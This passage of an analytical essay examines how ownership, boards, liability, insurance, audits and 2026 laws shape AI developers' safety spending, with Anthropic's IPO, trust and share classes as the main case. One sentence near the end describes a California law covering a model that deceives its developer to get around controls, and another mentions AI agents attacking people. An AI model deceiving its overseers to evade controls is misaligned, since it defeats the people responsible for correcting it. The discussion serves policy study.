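In the same filing, Anthropic also appealed to investors who admire capability. According to Mint, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and may give the company an advantage over its rivals. Investors knew about both the caution and the speed when they bought the shares, so it is impossible to tell from the price they paid which they valued more.

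Anthropic had by then lost a major customer over its restrictions. It held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon.

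The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, under a law that also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

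In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

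Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation. The appeals judges doubted the harm to its reputation because its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the designation. This is a weak reason for doubt, because the company was growing fast enough to obscure either a loss of several billion dollars or a gain from customers who admired the refusal. Its revenue for the first half of the year rose from $1.2 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

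The dispute still shows a gap in the argument that care is profitable. In Klein and Leffler's model, all customers want higher quality and leave if they don't get it. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's restrictions clearly and considered them a defect. Customers reward only the kinds of care they want, and the most powerful customers may want fewer restrictions than the public would choose.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories say the company uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, an economist known for his work on contracts, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin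 (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers.

The organisers' three main charges were that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint identified these as bills in California and New York. The first two charges rest largely on the company's own documents, so they are easier to verify than the third. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models that compete with Claude.

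Investors seemed unmoved. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading, according to Adevărul. Anthropic had publicly weakened its promise nine months earlier, so anyone who cared had had time to find out. The share price cannot show what would have happened without the criticism, and some investors may have thought the promise did little for safety. Even so, if investors strongly rewarded care, they should have shown it here.

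Critics may also be slow to speak up. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the funding for AI safety organisations, and that researchers keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs. The funding claim is sweeping, and more than 1,000 people did sign the statement. But if the argument is even partly right, some of the people best able to notice careless work have a reason not to report it, so customers are less likely to hear of it.

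### Whether talk of safety is marketing

Some critics think that companies talk about danger mainly to sell their products. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this argument in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. If a technology could destroy the world, investors may conclude that it is worth a great deal. A company can also present its own product as the safe alternative to its rivals'. Such warnings improve a company's reputation for both safety and capability, and they cost almost nothing to make.

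Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm its chatbot could do now. The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google went public, American regulators accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing, and most of its users stayed.

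The companies' defenders reply that the people making these warnings believe them. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering corporate spin to conclude that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. Ng concedes that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. The Pentagon contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but the company risked far more by defying the government, and a purely cynical company would probably have backed down. Anthropic also made a sacrifice when it later delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Neither choice proves that its safeguards work, because a sincere company can still be careless. Motives also don't settle the question for a cynical company,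 which can be careful if its customers are able to check.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the November statement. In a later essay, quoted by KTVU, Amodei explained why he continues to build a technology he considers dangerous. He argued that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This answers the charge of hypocrisy only for readers who trust the company to recognise when it should stop.

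Critics also accuse established companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release their models for anyone to use. Albergotti reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that the main duties in the California safety law Anthropic had supported apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

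That threshold is a strong answer for start-ups, but it does not protect a large rival that spends less on safety. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking too much regulation, while the Center for AI Safety accuses it of weakening safety bills. Both could be right if Anthropic wants rules that it already meets. Such rules would cost it little and might slow a competitor, but they would also require that competitor to take some of the same precautions.

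## The case that owners and boards decide

According to the ownership account, the owners and directors who approve a company's safety budget and can dismiss its chief executive set the balance between speed and safety. Customers, employees and critics can press the company to be careful, but they don't make these decisions. Two companies could face the same rivals and hold the same beliefs about the danger, yet only one might accept a costly delay, because different owners and directors hold the votes.

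In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Suppose a six-month delay would cost the company $10 billion and spare outsiders $50 billion of expected harm. Directors who answer only to shareholders will probably refuse the delay, even if they think it would be right, while directors appointed by someone else might agree to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given a body with a public mission the power to appoint directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the members of such bodies "mission guardians". Investors do not choose these guardians, but the guardians can override investors for the sake of the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company where the aims of investors and guardians conflicted so sharply, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

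### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

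This duty allows directors to give up profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the duty doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not their results.

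Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

The seven co-founders have a separate source of power. Through a company called Founder LLC they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic has five classes of share in all, and only Classes A and N give their holders a claim on its profits:

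| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public shareholders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters, 49.9% in total |
| F | The seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
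| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, so any four of them can cast its full 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6%. Together, the founders hold about 61% of the votes but own only about 9% of the company, counting everyone's stock options and unvested shares.

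This arrangement could end. In September 2026 The Information reported that the founders would keep their special votes as long as three of the seven held a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. If one group stands for election each year, shareholders will need at least two elections to replace most of the board.

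### Who would win a dispute over a costly delay

Suppose some people at Anthropic want to hold back a new model for six months, and the delay would cut the company's value by 5%, or $75 billion. The result would depend on who wanted the delay and who opposed it:

| Who wants the delay | Who opposes it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and founders | Public shareholders | The model waits |
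| Trust | Founders | The model waits, unless employees help the founders overrule the trust |
| Founders | Trust | The model waits, unless the trust's directors replace the management |
| Public shareholders | Trust and founders | The company releases the model |

Public shareholders are the weakest group. Those who bought shares in the flotation have about 6.5% of the general votes, and all holders other than the founders have less than 39% combined, so they could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. They could sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but that takes time and works only if many of them sell.

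A dispute between the trust and the founders is harder to predict. Business Standard reported that the board had seven seats, so the trust would elect at least four directors. Those four could outvote the other three, order the delay and, if necessary, replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. If those directors sided with Amodei, the trust could remove them and elect others.

But the founders might then turn to the employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The Information had described the employees' special shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees decide the most important disputes, because only the trust and the founders could seriously oppose each other.

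The parties would also lose very different amounts of money. At the first day's closing price, each founder's shares were worth about $23 billion, so a 5% fall would cost each of them nearly $1.2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to around $230 million. Trustees would lose nothing, which makes it easier for them to support caution, but they would also lose no money if they approved a reckless launch.

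The directors whom the trust elects may have a financial interest even though the trustees do not. Financial Express reported that Christopher Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, planned to buy $3 million of shares in the flotation. A 5% fall in the share price would cost him $150,000, which is small compared with the founders' losses.

### What the flotation changed

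On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million, and kept more than 98% of their holding.

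Before the flotation, a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trust by dismissing its guardians, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They note that Anthropic had not published the full details. Fried told Fortune that the threat of dismissal made the arrangement workable, because guardians who expect investors to dismiss them will back down first.

Suppose that dismissing the trust would cost investors $30 billion, because some staff would leave and customers would lose confidence. Investors would then accept a delay that cost them $20 billion, but not one that cost $50 billion. The kill switch therefore lets guardians insist only on cheap precautions, even though a dangerous model may need expensive ones.

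Outside investors can probably no longer overrule the trust on their own. If the founders' special share counts in such a vote, nobody can assemble even a simple majority without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the people who run the company and their staff now hold the power to overrule the trust. That protects the trust from a hostile investor but not from the managers it is supposed to supervise.

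Even before the flotation, people outside the company disagreed about how secure the trust was. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined an earlier version of the company's charter. It concluded that the trust's special share would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then. This is hard to reconcile with a provision that lets stockholders dismiss the trust, unless the terms of that provision were in another document.

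Anthropic's need for money may limit its founders more than shareholders' votes do. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the flotation at $131 billion. Even with the $107 billion it then raised, it has less than a third of what it has committed. It must get the rest from customers, lenders or new investors, so a long delay could leave it unable to pay its suppliers, who can enforce their contracts without a vote.

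Some investors also have interests of their own. Google owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing services and competes with it. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that technology companies can use their influence over AI start-ups to advance their own interests at the expense of safety.

### OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. They had no duty to increase investors' profits, and investors could not overrule them, so on paper few boards have had more freedom to put safety first.

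In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many held shares in the company, which investors valued at more than $80 billion. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Microsoft and other investors also campaigned for Altman's return. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and all but one of the directors who had served before his dismissal eventually left the board.

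OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed but still lost, because the company was worth little without its staff, who had somewhere else to go. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is therefore only as useful as its ability to keep the company running afterwards. The directors might have done better if they had prepared the staff, lined up a successor and explained their decision, so the episode does not prove that success was impossible.

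It is also unclear how much of the dispute was about safety. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the board's reason. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them, which would worry a board whatever its views on AI. The case is strong evidence of what happens when directors and staff disagree about a chief executive, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a board ordered one expensive delay and kept the chief executive.

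Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's guardians failed in the same way as those at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever then faced boycotts, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted.

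Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, and the chief executive they distrusted ended up with more allies on the board. Many of the most safety-minded researchers later left. The case shows that guardians can be too bold as well as too timid.

However, these are only two cases, and one concerned ice cream rather than AI. It is also unclear whether safety suffered overall when researchers left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. His move weakened OpenAI's safety work but strengthened Anthropic's, so the total may have changed little.

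### OpenAI's foundation since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions related to safety. Investors still cannot revoke these powers. They are stronger than the powers of Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of the board.

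But nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, and Fried says that Altman selected the current board himself. If the same people approve a launch for the company and then review it for the foundation, the review is unlikely to stop many launches. Anthropic's trustees have less formal power, but they are less involved in the decisions they are meant to check.

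Delaware and California provide some outside supervision because they regulate the nonprofit. Their attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security, so Fried doubts it matters much that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement. He worries more about what will happen when the company goes public, perhaps in 2027. If investors will not pay a good price for shares in a company that guardians control, he expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

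Fried accepts that the present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but argues that a structure has to work for decades, under people who are not yet known. The same applies to Anthropic, whose founders will eventually retire and whose trustees will change.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

None of the other three large American developers has guardians of this kind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, have long held a narrow majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through super-voting shares, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites as a precedent for Anthropic's plan. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, but power remained concentrated with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times.

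These companies can have safety committees and employ excellent safety researchers, but nobody with a separate mandate can replace the directors over the founder's objection. The founder can therefore accept large losses for the sake of safety without fear of dismissal, but can also ignore almost anyone who urges caution.

Meta shows what can go wrong when investors can't vote out the person in charge. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at its annual meetings, but the company resisted. If investors could have voted Zuckerberg out, they might have forced a change earlier, although many would probably have been content with the profits.

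Founder control cannot by itself explain how careful a company is. One founder dominates Meta and another dominates xAI, yet the Future of Life Institute graded Meta well above xAI. The grades cover safety practices, which depend on many things besides who controls the votes. A comparison of so few companies cannot separate the effect of ownership from those of size, age and the founder's own opinions.

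### Whether profit wins whatever the structure

Sceptics think none of these arrangements will hold. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies with a social purpose tend to start putting profit first, perhaps inevitably. It calls employees who receive shares "superstakeholders", because they are essential to the company and likely to care more about its value than its social mission. OpenAI's staff in 2023 fit this description well, because many stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed.

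Fried and Reiter describe several other sources of the same pressure. A company that needs billions of dollars has to please the people who can provide the money, and venture capitalists who pay in stages can ask for changes before each payment. An irreplaceable founder can refuse to prioritize safety. Directors who represent the public have no money or shareholders behind them, so some scholars regard their influence as largely symbolic.

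Anthropic's employee share class may strengthen this pressure. It gives superstakeholders a formal vote, and since the flotation they have been able to see the price of their shares every day. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some might be less willing than outside investors to overrule the trust for money. Nobody will know how they would vote until there is a real dispute.

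Independent scores partly support the sceptics. SaferAI, which grades how AI companies manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI objected that a revised safety policy had replaced some measurable limits with vaguer ones. It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter that recounts these changes, observes that Anthropic's valuation rose at every step, and that the company weakened its safety policy further in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion.

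One would expect this pattern if investors' money had gradually loosened the company's commitments, but also if Anthropic had learned that its early limits were impractical, or if competition had forced every developer to relax its commitments. The scores measure how precise and verifiable a company's risk management is, not who controls the company. They show that the trust did not prevent the changes, but the trustees may have agreed with them.

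The Pentagon dispute is evidence on the other side. An ordinary board under pressure from shareholders might have dropped the restrictions on military use that Anthropic kept. But the company's leaders made that choice before they had their special votes, so the new structure cannot explain it. The structure can only make a similar refusal safer for them in future.

The best argument for founder control is that founders who believe a model is too dangerous can act on that belief for as long as the company can pay its bills. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if doing so lowers the share price. Shareholders who dislike such a decision cannot remove the founders for it.

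The same protection that keeps investors from forcing the founders to speed up also keeps investors from forcing them to slow down if they overrate their safeguards. The seven left OpenAI together and have run Anthropic together for five years, and some have known each other for more than a decade. They probably share many assumptions, so a vote among them is a weaker check on error than a vote among seven strangers.

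The trust is the main internal remedy, and it will work only if its members can recognise a technical mistake. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a leader in global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know a good deal about managing large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has long tested dangerous products. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. To overrule the founders on a technical question, its members would probably have to rely on advice from the founders' employees.

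Guardians at one company also have a limited effect if its rivals have no guardians. Fried and Reiter argue that "unguarded" companies will rush to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded one gives up. Trustees who expect this face the same pressure to race as any founder.

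## The case that safety needs outside accountability

The case for outside accountability is that developers will spend enough on safety only when someone outside the company can make them bear the consequences of failure. A law can bind every developer at once, including those whose founders answer to nobody, while guardians inside one company cannot slow its rivals. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, took this view when he signed an AI safety law in July 2026. He said the alternative was to let a few companies "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

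### Liability as a price on risk

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under both rules, a company can weigh what it would pay for harming strangers against the cost of precautions.

Suppose an accident with a new model would do $20 billion of harm, and the developer can choose between four levels of precaution. Its total cost is what it spends on precautions plus the damages it can expect to pay under strict liability:

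| Precautions | Price | Chance of an accident | Total cost if the company can pay all $20 billion | Total cost if it can pay only $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 2% | $400 million | $160 million |
| Moderate | $50 million | 1% | $250 million | $130 million |
| Thorough | $150 million | 0.4% | $230 million | $182 million |
| Extreme | $300 million | 0.3% | $360 million | $324 million |

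A company that can pay for all the harm from an accident chooses thorough precautions, which also cost society the least. It does not spend more, because another $150 million on precautions would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. With no liability, the company would take only basic precautions.

### Harm too large to pay for

The last column shows what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, in a 1986 paper of that name. A court cannot take more than a company owns. A company with $8 billion therefore treats a $20 billion accident as if it would cost $8 billion. It chooses the precautions that minimise

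x + p(x) × min(H, A),

where x is the price of the precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident with those precautions, H is the harm and A is what the company owns. In the example it settles for moderate precautions, which saves it $100 million but adds $120 million to the expected harm. It would take the same precautions if the accident would cost $20 trillion.

Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a company's assets fall somewhat short of the harm it could cause. Suppose a company owns $11 billion. Under strict liability, moderate precautions would cost it $160 million in total and thorough ones $194 million, so it does too little. Under a negligence rule that requires thorough precautions, a company that takes them owes no damages, so they cost it only $150 million and it takes them. But to apply this rule, a court has to know what thorough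 precautions are, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

The richest developers could pay for most accidents. A $20 billion claim would not bankrupt Anthropic, which is valued at about $1.5 trillion. But much of that value depends on profits that investors expect in future, and a catastrophe might wipe it out just when victims sought compensation. Nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone, and even one that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm at the $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. That is more than six times Anthropic's value.

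Liability also depends on proof. If victims win only one case in ten because they usually cannot prove whose AI agent attacked them, a company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

### When insurance lowers the risk

A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims could recover more than the developer owns. If the company with $8 billion in the example had to insure against the full $20 billion of harm, an insurer that could see its precautions would charge at least $400 million if they were basic and $80 million if they were thorough. The company would then choose thorough precautions. It would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because its total cost would be $230 million, compared with $130 million if it went uninsured and took moderate precautions.

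If the insurer cannot see the company's precautions and charges $200 million regardless, the company will take only basic ones, because the insurer pays for any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurance would raise the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%, although the victims would receive compensation.

Insurance therefore reduces harm only if insurers do enough to offset moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways to do this, such as leaving customers to pay part of each loss, inspecting their work, refusing cover to careless companies and paying for safety research. But insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or helped customers avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information.

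Cristian Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to help prevent catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those accidents and psychological biases about them are strongest. An insurer could correct for a founder's overconfidence. A founder who puts the chance of an accident at 0.2% when it is really 2% will expect to pay only a tenth of the true average damages, but an insurer that knows the true risk will charge a premium that reflects it.

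Trout does not expect this to happen without a law. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, from a specialist insurer that covers a few major developers. Ideally the developers would own the insurer jointly, so that each would lose money if another had an accident and would want the others inspected. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, since the losses would then stay with the developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though he says the company did not fund the research.

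Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. An insurer that charges far too little may look successful for years before the first disaster. It can also go bankrupt. A $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

### How a weak safety standard can backfire

A regulator can require precautions before anyone suffers harm, so a minimum standard can work even if the company could never pay for an accident. But a weak standard applied to the wrong firm may do more harm than good.

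*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it to a use such as medical screening. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which depends on the final product.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the two firms split equally, and adding x units costs a firm x² million dollars. Without regulation, each firm adds half a unit, because beyond that point additional safety would cost it more than the $1 million per unit it receives. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 1.

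If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway:

| Minimum standard | Safety of the developer's model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
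| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | $840,000 | $840,000 |

The weak standard makes the product less safe and moves most of the specialist's profit to the developer, while the stronger pair of standards makes the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would normally stop at half a unit because the other takes half of the return. If both have to go further, each also earns from the other's work.

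Laufer and colleagues also worked through an example with three specialists in different fields, in which customers care about performance as well as safety. A standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while a standard for the developer alone raised it slightly in all of them.

In this model, customers pay for safety and nobody else gets hurt, so it cannot show how much regulation a catastrophic risk would justify. But it does give lawmakers a reason not to leave safety to the businesses that use AI. New laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid that mistake by applying to the developers.

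### What an auditor can see, and who pays

An auditor can find neglect before it causes harm. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. Much of the law requires a developer to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, so a company could pass its audit by following a poor plan.

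The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that passed the state senate, gave the auditor access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer could forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and could require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish the auditor's report but may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

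The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Senate's version prohibited payments that depend on the result and barred auditors with a financial interest in the developer. An auditor would still know that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

An experiment on pollution shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than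 measuring smoke, but a state could easily choose and pay AI auditors the same way.

Even honest audits lose part of their benefit in Gan's race model, because companies respond by racing faster unless a rule limits their speed.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The federal government relies on a promise from AI companies that has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who called it morally binding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check that the controls work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,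 attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported.

The White House announced a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to keep its models out of other people's systems. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six auditors could each apply a different standard.

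Three states have passed laws with penalties. Their strictest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely.

| Rule | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | An auditor that the company hires | None |
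| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay", for the riskiest models | The European Commission can test models itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

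All three states require a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Commission can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision about whether to delay a model. The EU's maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion for a company with $32.6 billion in annual revenue, twice Anthropic's figure for those six months.

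Earlier versions of both states' legislation set larger penalties. New York's original law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had also lowered its maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53.

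According to the same analysis, legislators narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test for such behaviour. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under SB 53.

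The states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only summaries. Regulators can therefore learn from an accident that a company would rather hide, but customers may never find out which company had it.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

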